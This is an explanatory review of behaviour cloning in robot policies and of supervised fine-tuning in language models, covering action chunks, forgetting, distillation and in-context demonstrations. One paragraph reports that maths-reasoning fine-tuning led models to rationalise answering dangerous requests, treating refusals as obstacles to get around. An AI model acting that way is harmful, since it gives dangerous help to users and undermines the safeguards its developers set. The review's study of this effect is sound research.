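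The policies' success rate held steady or improved long after they had begun to overfit, while their error on held-out demonstrations rose. More data sometimes made them worse. On a task with a single block, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000, and on another task 30,000 did slightly worse than 10,000. The differences were statistically significant, with four separately drawn datasets of each size. Researchers working on self-driving cars and real robots had seen the same effect and suspected that the extra data was of a different kind, but here the same script generated all the demonstrations. The effect persisted in a model four times larger, with 540 million weights.

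Park and Levine's best guess is that an overfitted policy stays close to the recorded motion nearest its current situation, so it strays less into situations where it has no data. They did not test this directly. It would be a poor reason to collect fewer demonstrations, because Lin and colleagues gained a lot from adding new rooms and objects, whereas the larger dataset in OCBench only added more data of the same kind.

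In another test, Park and Levine changed only the scale of the inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by ten or by a tenth. All the policies had the same information and unlimited demonstrations, and their training and validation errors were almost identical, yet their success rates were very different. To find out why, Park and Levine ran the script from the situations each policy reached and compared its actions with the policy's. The difference between the two tracked success better than the validation error did. This difference is the quantity in Ross and colleagues' linear bound, and normally only an expert's corrections can reveal it.

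Predicting actions in chunks had the most dramatic effect. On two tasks, one with a block and one based on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that predicted 25 actions and carried them all out did well. More data could not have closed the gap, since the supply was already unlimited.

### Pauses, drift and action chunks

Surprisingly, a robot can do better by ignoring its camera for half a second. One explanation is compounding error, as in the calculation above. The other is that people's actions depend on more than what a camera shows at any one moment.

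Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer. The person moves the gripper down to the handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. Suppose the person waits for nine steps and pulls on the tenth, and the picture stays the same throughout. A policy that has only the current picture can do no better than pull with a probability of one in ten at each step. It will pull within the first five steps 41% of the time, perhaps before the grip is secure, and 12% of the time it will still be waiting after twenty. If a policy instead predicts a long enough chunk of actions from just before the pause, that chunk can include the whole wait and the pull.

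A demonstrator is called Markovian if their next action depends only on the present situation. The person at the drawer is not Markovian, because their next action depends on how long they have waited.

Lazzati and colleagues separated the possible benefits of chunks by testing a policy that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. This delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if it works as well as chunks, the benefit of chunks cannot come from making fewer decisions. They also tested a version that uses a random delay at each step. The table gives success rates in simulation, using the best chunk length or delay for each task.

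| Task | One action at a time | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 LIBERO tasks, average | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can into bin | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Two-arm transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay did better than chunks on the LIBERO tasks, even though it makes the policy act on out-of-date information. The delay can help for two reasons. The older observation comes from before the pause, so it helps the policy time the next movement. It also comes from a moment when the robot had drifted less, so it is more like the training data. The worst-case bound for a delayed policy is the same as for chunks.

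On the other tasks in the table, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like that of an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel. A network that learns to predict chunks learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. A random delay uses all of these predictions, and it performed nearly as well as chunks in every simulated setting. On a real arm, with 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks and 50 trials per method, a random delay matched or beat chunks.

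If that is right, a real ensemble should do better still. When Lazzati and colleagues trained several chunking networks from different random starting points and combined them, success rose from 12.6% to 41.5% on the transport task and from 75.2% to 87.6% on hanging a tool. The ensemble takes several times as much computing but no more of the demonstrator's time.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute the benefit of carrying out long stretches of a chunk mainly to the demonstrator. When they replaced a non-Markovian demonstrator with a Markovian one in four simulated tasks and changed nothing else, the benefit disappeared, and it became best to carry out a single action before looking again. On a furniture-assembly task, they also tried to reduce compounding error directly, using human-gated DAgger and other methods, but this had a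 much smaller effect on the best number of actions to carry out.

However, some evidence suggests that compounding error is part of why chunks help. Across the 90 LIBERO tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much the demonstrator depended on the past and how much chunks helped. On some tasks, a single-step policy predicted the demonstrator's actions about as accurately as a delayed one but still failed more often. When Park and Levine had their script choose a new random plan at every step, which removes any dependence on earlier plans, the advantage of chunks shrank but did not disappear. Zeng and colleagues discuss an earlier result in which chunks helped with a Markovian demonstrator. They suspect that the training dataset was too small, or that discarding the demonstrator's failures, about 30% of its attempts, had made the remaining data non-Markovian.

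Both causes seem real, and they make each other worse, since a badly timed pull on the drawer puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation where it makes further errors. How much each contributes probably depends on the amount of data and on how often the robot acts. Lazzati and colleagues ran most of their tests at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could no longer match chunks, and treating each run of five actions as a single unit improved performance a good deal. The researchers suggest that people adjust their hand movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so at high rates many consecutive recorded actions belong to one decision. On OCBench, which runs at 50 actions a second, random delays worked well but still not as well as chunks.

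### Why more memory can make a policy worse

Giving a policy a record of past states can help it infer how long the person has been waiting, but it can also hurt performance. When Park and Levine gave policies the previous 24 states as well as the current one, the policies predicted the script's actions more accurately but did worse at the task, again with an unlimited supply of demonstrations.

One possible reason is causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues described in 2019. A policy with access to the past may learn to repeat the last action, because people usually carry on with what they are doing. In a 200-step demonstration where the gripper opens or closes only twice, repeating the previous command gives the correct gripper command in 99% of steps. But a robot that starts with its gripper open and follows this rule never closes it. In the recordings, the previous command and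 the reason for it always go together, so the loss does not distinguish a policy that has learned the reason from one that has learned to repeat the command.

ALVINN had a similar problem, even though it had no memory. Pomerleau trained it on a faint dirt road with a clear ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back it swerved from side to side. When he examined the network's internal units, he found that it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The ditch's position had predicted the driver's steering well during training. Pomerleau advised training on enough different roads that no such accidental feature reliably predicts the steering.

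DAgger's corrections help for the same reason. If the policy keeps the gripper open around a can, the expert labels that state "close", and training on that example makes the policy less likely to repeat its last command.

Another, simpler explanation for the poor results with memory is that a longer record can differ from the training data in more ways. A single slip appears in all of the next 24 inputs.

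Memory can also help. It raised success rates in the robomimic study, most of all with beginners' demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues found that policies with a long enough record of the past did best when they carried out one action at a time, and that these policies beat those with short records and long chunks. Their new way of encoding observations, designed to make long records easier to learn from, may explain some of the difference from Park and Levine's result. The disagreement matters in practice because long chunks slow a robot's reactions.

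### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

A cloned policy always produces an action, even when its training offers no guidance for the situation. Goel and colleagues (May 2026) studied policies that can also stop. In their example, a car trained on dry, sunny roads meets a blizzard and would do better to pull over than to attempt a normal turn.

SeqRejectron requires complete demonstrations from the original setting, and recordings from the new one that show what the expert encountered but not what the expert did. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows the road but not the steering. The method first finds the policies that agree with every complete demonstration. One of them drives the car, and a few others act as validators. Before each action, the computer compares their choices, and the car stops at the first disagreement. Since all of these policies fit the demonstrations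 perfectly, a disagreement means that the demonstrations don't determine what to do.

The danger is that the driving policy departs from what the expert would do before it departs from any validator. Suppose K validators and the expert's rule were all drawn at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the driving policy departs from the expert's rule first would be at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. The expert's rule is not drawn at random, but Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that some way of choosing the validators gives the same protection whichever rule the expert follows. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of candidate policies.

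With n recordings from each setting, the chance of stopping needlessly in the original setting and the extra loss in the new one both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes about four times as many recordings. When the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, a single disagreement means little, so the method adds up small differences between the policies and stops when the total passes a limit. This approach needs more data.

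The guarantee covers only what happens before the policy stops. This is reasonable for invoice software, since stopping means leaving the invoice for the clerk, whose decision can become a new training example. But a car that stops in the fast lane is in danger, so someone still has to design a safe way for it to pull over.

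## What brief fine-tuning changes in a language model

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning applied to text. Each demonstration is a prompt and an answer someone wrote for it. The observation is all the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model chooses among separate tokens, so it cannot average two good answers, but it must still continue from its own mistakes.

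### One prompt and one answer

Developers usually count errors only in the answer, as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L(w) = −Σₜ log π_w(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The prompt affects every prediction, but the model gets no training in writing prompts.

Suppose the prompt is "Invoice from Hartley Paper, 3 March. Folder?" and the clerk's answer is "March", followed by a marker that ends the answer. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "March" a probability of 0.2, "April" 0.1, and "The" 0.7, because the model tends to answer in full sentences. After "March", it gives the end marker a probability of only 0.05. The loss on the clerk's answer is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.05 = 1.61 + 3.00 = 4.61.

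The network's last layer gives each token a score, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. A gradient descent step of size 1 on these scores would raise the score of the correct token, "March", by 0.8, lower "The" by 0.7 and lower "April" by 0.1. Their probabilities would change from 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.39 and 0.10, and the loss on this token would fall from 1.61 to 0.69. A real gradient step usually changes the scores by much less. It does so by changing the weights that produce them, so it also affects the answers to other prompts.

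"March" was already twice as likely as "April" before this fine-tuning step. Nearly all the probability "March" gained came from "The", so the example mainly taught the model to answer in one word.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 31 gradient steps per pass through the data. They chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, after roughly 160 to 310 steps. They could not rely on prediction error because, as with robot policies, it did not track the quality of the results.

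### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, which leaves the model unchanged at first, and training adjusts only A and B. A firm can then keep one copy of a large model and a small adapter for each job.

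The saving comes with a restriction, since a LoRA adapter of rank 8 can change a layer's output in only eight independent directions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that full fine-tuning changes the weights at full rank, so LoRA makes a different change to the model. It is unclear how much this matters for difficult skills. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites one comparison in which LoRA came close to full fine-tuning on reasoning, and another in which a model could not learn to correct itself with LoRA. The second comparison used only a very small model and artificial data.

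### Selecting abilities from pretraining

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, added 250 that they mostly wrote themselves, and fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on all 1,000.

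People then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and as good as that of Google's Bard in 58%. It also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Its 1,000 fine-tuning examples included no conversations, yet the model could hold one, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

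These results fit the hypothesis, but a reader may prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong. The hypothesis also did not define what it means for a model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by looking for the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

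C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program P can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. It can use the model and standard software libraries, which don't count toward its length. If a short P is enough to do the task, most of the information the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length of P, so the programs found so far give only an upper limit on it.

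On a set of school maths problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. At such lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts with a few examples. A 7-billion-weight network with random weights learned almost nothing from examples alone. When the researchers tried to adapt it, it never scored above 1.1%, while the same network reached 67.6% after pretraining.

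### Small sets of expert demonstrations

Difficult reasoning is a harder test of the hypothesis than tone or format. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions with step-by-step reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

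Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than the answers. They removed questions that either of two existing models could solve, then sampled the rest across 50 subjects, favouring long solutions. This selection mattered, since training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7% on the 30-problem exam. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which differs from the result for the chosen 1,000 by a single problem.

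In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. They compare this with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on far more examples, but they did not start from that model, so the difference does not measure what the 817 examples added. They argue that a few demonstrations are enough when pretraining has already covered the subject and the model has room to write out long reasoning.

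*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks and recorded every step until each task succeeded. After fine-tuning on these recordings, the model GLM-4.5 scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten such tasks, up from 45.1%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset gave only 47.8%.

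The evidence from LIMI is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Its 78 recordings averaged 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, over four times as many as the 1,000 examples in LIMA. The 10,000 examples in the comparison set were of a different kind, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity. The sample task in the paper, building a Gomoku game with a computer opponent, also closely resembles one of the ten test tasks. On other benchmarks, run without the command-line tool used for the recordings, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

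### What more examples and longer training add

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance kept improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. This held for maths, coding, following instructions and questions that require several facts. If fine-tuning only selected a format, performance should level off after a few examples. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

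Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the amount of information a task needs depends on the target score. In their tests, a few hundred bytes improved scores greatly, but one 3-billion-weight model reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Both findings can be true if the first large gain comes from abilities the model already has and the last few points need much more training. For the invoice clerk, twenty examples might be enough for ordinary invoices but not for unusual ones.

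The length of training matters too. Ren and colleagues trained models on 20,480 maths problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, the models were much better at maths but had improved little at coding and science, and had become worse at following instructions. Most of these scores recovered with further training, and after eight passes they were higher than before training. Someone who stopped early would have concluded that the training did not generalise.

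Repeating examples also worked better than adding new ones when the number of gradient steps and the batch size were fixed. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME, against 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 66.0%. But performance fell in almost every area, including maths, with a high learning rate and 16 passes.

### Copying answers without the ability behind them

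Small sets of demonstrations increasingly come from a stronger model, a practice known as distillation. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models they fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers imitated its confident style much better than its accuracy, but people rating the models' answers were often impressed anyway.

Ren and colleagues ran experiments that help explain when this happens. They trained the same 14-billion-weight model on different sets of about 20,000 examples each. The first three sets in the table use the same maths problems, and the fourth uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

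| Training examples | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with the full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Maths, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Maths, solutions written by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with the full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

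The final solutions were identical in the first two sets, so the large difference in AIME scores comes from the recorded trial and error. Training on the solutions written by people gave the worst results, probably because they were short and often skipped steps. Halbert's recordings of office work had the same gap. Training on Countdown nearly tripled the AIME score, even though Countdown teaches almost no mathematics. The model probably learned a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and backing up, which it could apply to mathematics it already knew.

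That explanation applies only if the model already has the knowledge. Training on Countdown raised a weaker model's AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. When Ren and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on the maths examples with full reasoning, its answers matched the typical length of its teacher's, but its accuracy improved little or not at all.

Distillation has worked well with a capable student and enough examples of full reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on 800,000 examples, mostly from its much larger model R1. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, the student scored 72.6% on AIME, and R1 scored 79.8%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that distillation can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases.

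### Teaching new facts

Fine-tuning is a poor way to give a model facts it lacks. Suppose the clerk's examples send Hartley Paper's invoices to the Facilities folder, and nothing in the prompt or in pretraining links the two. The model can lower its loss by memorising this pair, but it may also learn to name a specific folder when it has no grounds for one. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which using fine-tuning to add new knowledge made a model invent more false statements. But Raghavendra and colleagues found that suitable training makes a model much better at using new knowledge in questions that combine several facts. A list of suppliers changes often, so it is simpler to put it in the model's input.

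### Changed rules, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on someone else's answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own, weighted by how well they scored:

L_RL(π) = −E_{x∼D, y∼π} [ A(x, y) log π(y | x) ]

Here y ∼ π means the model itself wrote the answer, and A is how much better that answer scored than other answers to the same prompt. A checking program or a reward model might supply the score.

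*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by changing the rules after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt included the new rule each time. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computing.

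| Test with changed rules | Before | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores count solved games, and the navigation scores count correct steps. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is much larger than any of the gains from reinforcement learning. This drop suggests that the model kept following the old rule even though the prompt stated the new one.

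When Chu and colleagues used reinforcement learning without initial supervised fine-tuning, every run failed because the model's answers were too rambling to receive a usable score. Reinforcement learning also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning. The gains varied with how many times the model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. Its card-game score under changed rules improved by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

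Later results suggest that the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is too general. Ren and colleagues point out that the demonstrations in that paper did not include long reasoning. When they compared the two methods using the same model, questions and number of updates, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks. They did not match total computing, and they caution that reinforcement learning is sensitive to how the developer sets the reward. In legal translation, by contrast, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently did better. The quality of the demonstrations probably matters at least as much as the choice of method.

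### Forgetting earlier skills

The same weights serve every task, so training on invoices can damage a model's ability to write code. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect existing skills. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested skills outside the training, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

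Their explanation concerns how far training moves the model's answers from the ones it would have given before. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

For example, suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.36, B with probability 0.04, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the probabilities become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the divergence from the original is 0.92. If the model instead learns from a demonstrator who always writes B, it learns to always give B, and the divergence is 3.22. Both trained models are always right, but the second has changed far more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and when answers are scored only as right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges on the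 correct policy closest to the original.

To test this, they used a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The divergence KL(original ‖ new) on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for at most 58% of the variation even in the small network. The tiny weight changes that Generalist AI measured after ten gradient steps are therefore weak evidence about what its robot model gained or lost.

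When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on supervised examples chosen to stay as close as possible to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, plain training on the language model's own correct answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from using the model's own answers. A developer could get some of this advantage by having the model draft several answers and the clerk choose a correct one, instead of having the clerk write each answer.

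Divergence only partly explains forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a 3-billion-weight model learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but that this training disrupted more of the internal circuits that earlier skills relied on.

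Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's refusals. After Ren and colleagues trained models on maths with full reasoning, the models gave harmful answers to dangerous requests much more often. Reasoning that justified answering, for instance by claiming that the answer was for educational purposes, appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles and treated the refusal as another one.

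*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a newer method by Shenfeld and colleagues that reduces forgetting without requiring a score. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, and a teacher version of the model, which has a demonstration in its input, corrects that answer. The model therefore trains on its own text, guided by the demonstration.

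## Doing a task without being trained on it first

If brief fine-tuning mainly draws on abilities a model already has, a developer may sometimes be able to skip it. In 2026 several companies showed robots doing new tasks after a single demonstration, or after just an instruction. They all describe this as working without training on the task, but they mean quite different things by it.

### Degrees of "untrained"

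Suppose a robot folds a pillowcase, and its developer says that nobody trained it to do so. That could mean that:

- nobody changed the model's weights for the task, but someone put a demonstration of it in the model's input;
- the model received only an instruction, such as "fold the pillowcase";
- the developer never collected recordings of anyone folding a pillowcase;
- nothing in the training data resembles folding a pillowcase, which would also rule out towels, sheets and shirts.

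A robot may need a demonstration or only an instruction to do a task, whether or not its training data included that task. For example, a robot that folds a pillowcase from an instruction alone may have had a thousand examples of pillowcase folding in its pretraining data. Roboticists use the term "zero-shot" for several of these combinations, and also for a robot doing a task that only other robots did in the training data.

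It is very hard to establish that the training data contained nothing similar to the task, because recordings always contain more than developers set out to collect. A clip labelled "tidy the kitchen" may include someone folding a tea towel, and a search of the labels would miss it. Watching all the footage is impractical. The chipmaker Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 partly on 402,730 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). One person would need 46 years to watch that much video without a break.

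Many robot models also start from a network pretrained on images and text from the web, so a robot with no recordings of pillowcases may still have been trained on thousands of pictures of them. Nobody has defined how different two tasks must be before they no longer count as similar.

### One demonstration in the input

GEN-1.5's input holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. To teach the model a task, a person drags a recording of 3 to 12 seconds into the input, and the robot's live observations fill the rest. The recording normally contains movements as well as images, so it comes from someone working with a pair of handheld grippers or from an earlier run of the robot. Adding the demonstration d changes the policy from π(a | o) to π(a | o, d). The weights stay the same, so the robot keeps the skill only as long as d stays in the input.

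The 59% average success rate from a single demonstration is modest but surprising, because Generalist AI did nothing in training to encourage this ability. Pretraining used continuous stretches of recordings, so the model had never received an input that jumps from one scene to another, as this one does when the demonstration ends and the live view begins.

The company finds the cause hard to pinpoint and offers two guesses. The first is that physical work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes makes the same movements again and again, so a model trained to predict the next action predicts better by detecting a cycle and continuing it. A demonstration followed by a similar scene would then look like a cycle about to repeat. The second guess draws on research linking in-context learning in language models to data where rare items appear in bursts. Recordings of physical work may have the same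 pattern.

A robot can also combine demonstrations. When Generalist AI put two recordings in the input, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did one task and then the other, with movements in between that neither recording contained. A recording from a simulator worked on a real robot for some tasks, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. In some cases, a person doing the task by hand in front of the robot's cameras was enough.

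### One to ten gradient steps

GEN-1.5 reached 83% after ten gradient steps. On one held-out task, it reached 66.5% after a single step on one minute of data, with a procedure Generalist AI had not tuned. But fine-tuning is not always the better choice for a quick first attempt. In some cases, the model did better with a demonstration in its input than after one to five steps of training on the same data.

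Generalist AI's previous model, GEN-1, needed about an hour of robot data for each result, though the company was then aiming for much higher reliability. GEN-1's pretraining data contained no robots, so each fine-tuning run had to teach it both the robot's body and the task.

The ten fine-tuning steps changed the weights only slightly, but in a different direction for each task. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than put the model into a general working mode.

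The briefly fine-tuned models also did things nobody had demonstrated or asked for. Generalist AI trained one for a single step on putting a block into a bowl, then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot took the paper off, put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back. Another robot that was trained to sweep with a brush swept with a banana. Others used their free hand to remove a Lego brick stuck to their fingertips.

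This improvisation was stronger after fewer gradient steps, presumably because a lightly trained model stays closer to the wide range of behaviour in its pretraining. Improvising is useful when paper covers the bowl. But some robots started sorting blocks by colour, which an owner who wanted one block in one bowl may regard as a mistake. Generalist AI says the models sometimes improvise like this but gives no rates, so it is unclear how often it helps.

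### A long task from one video

Thirty seconds is too short to show someone making coffee. Nvidia addressed this limit with RoboTTT, a model that can use about a thousand times as much past experience as earlier policies, according to Docca (2026) in *Practice Makes Precise*. The robotics company Skild AI also built a model for long tasks, called S1. In *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026, robots pot a plant, cook pancakes, make pour-over coffee and assemble a kit, each after one video of the task. These tasks take up to ten minutes and dozens of steps, and none of them was in S1's training data. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after a person started recording the video.

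Skild AI trained S1 specifically to follow demonstrations. It has published only an outline of the method, but the loss is presumably close to that of behaviour cloning with a demonstration added:

L(w) = −E [ log π_w(a | o, d) ]

Here o and a come from one recording, and d is a demonstration of the same task that may show a different room, camera angle or body. Copying the movements in d would therefore not reduce the loss much, so the model has to infer the demonstrator's goal and how much of the task is done.

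The training data also has to be varied enough to make the demonstration necessary. If every recording with a kettle and a cup showed someone pouring, a model could predict the actions from the kettle alone and ignore the demonstration. When the same objects appear in many tasks, only the demonstration shows which task to do.

To measure the benefit of demonstrations, Skild AI trained two kinds of policy on the same data, with the same amount of computing and nearly the same architecture. One received a demonstration of the task and the other an instruction in words. With 1,000 hours of data, the instructed policy did better on tasks from the training data, scoring 53% against 43%. The demonstration policy overtook it as the data grew. With 100,000 hours, the demonstration policy scored 66% on unseen tasks and the instructed policy scored 9%.

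These figures are average success rates per step, and people stepped in after failures so that testers could grade the remaining steps. The 66% is therefore not the chance that the robot makes a pancake unaided. If a job had ten steps and each succeeded 66% of the time independently, the robot would complete all ten in 1.6% of attempts. Real steps are not independent, and S1 often retries a step that fails. But the interventions kept errors from compounding as they would in ordinary use.

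The gap between 66% and 9% also partly reflects how much information the two policies received. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, the roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) explains that words are a poor substitute for showing because an instruction like "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which side of the fridge the jars belong on. A video of someone flipping a pancake shows where the spatula slides in and how far it turns. Skild AI does not specify how detailed its instructions were, and Physical Intelligence's experience with step-by-step instructions, described below, suggests that the level of detail could make a large difference.

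Skild AI also fine-tuned the instructed policy on between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations of the new tasks. The policy needed about 380 demonstrations to match S1 with one demonstration in its input. With 2,000, it reached 86%, well above S1. A single video is the better choice when a robot is needed the same day, but a factory that will do the same job for a year would probably still collect the data.

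S1 does not need an exact match between the video and the scene. It coped when objects had been moved or swapped for others with the same use, but did much worse when the objects were placed so that half the actions needed the opposite arm from the one in the demonstration. When the person in the video used a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, it watered the plant from the cup. A recording does not contain the demonstrator's reasons, as Halbert found with office software, so the model's understanding of the task's purpose must have come from its pretraining.

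Deepak Pathak, the company's chief executive, says his team looked for the source of the pancake flip by searching "all of our millions of hours of data" for flipping of any kind, and found none (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). If the search was thorough, this is good evidence that S1 can learn a new movement from one video. It is not evidence that S1 could have invented the flip, because the video showed it.

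### Telling a robot how to do the job

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, took another approach with its model π0.7. A person gives the robot an instruction for a new task and no demonstration. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, published in April 2026, describe a prompt that specifies how to do the job as well as what to do. It can contain:

- the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door";
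- up to three pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, from different cameras;
- labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for whether the robot is making a mistake;
- a choice between controlling the joints and controlling the position of the gripper.

The pictures, called subgoal images, show details that words leave out, such as where to grip the fridge handle. During use, a second model generates them, replacing them whenever the subtask changes or after four seconds. This model is based on an image-editing model with 14 billion weights, trained on pictures and video from the web.

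The labels deal with a problem that also troubled the robomimic study, where adding beginners' demonstrations could make a policy worse. Suppose 30% of the recorded folds are careful and the rest are sloppy. A policy that clones all of them will fold carefully about 30% of the time. If each recording has a quality label, the policy can learn both styles separately:

π(careful | o) = 0.3, but π(careful | o, quality = 5) ≈ 1

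In use, the operator always asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fastest in the training data. This lets the developers train on failures and on recordings of earlier models.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on the task of folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their recordings by speed and quality and trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding the poorer recordings kept improving the model when labels were used, but could make it worse when they weren't.

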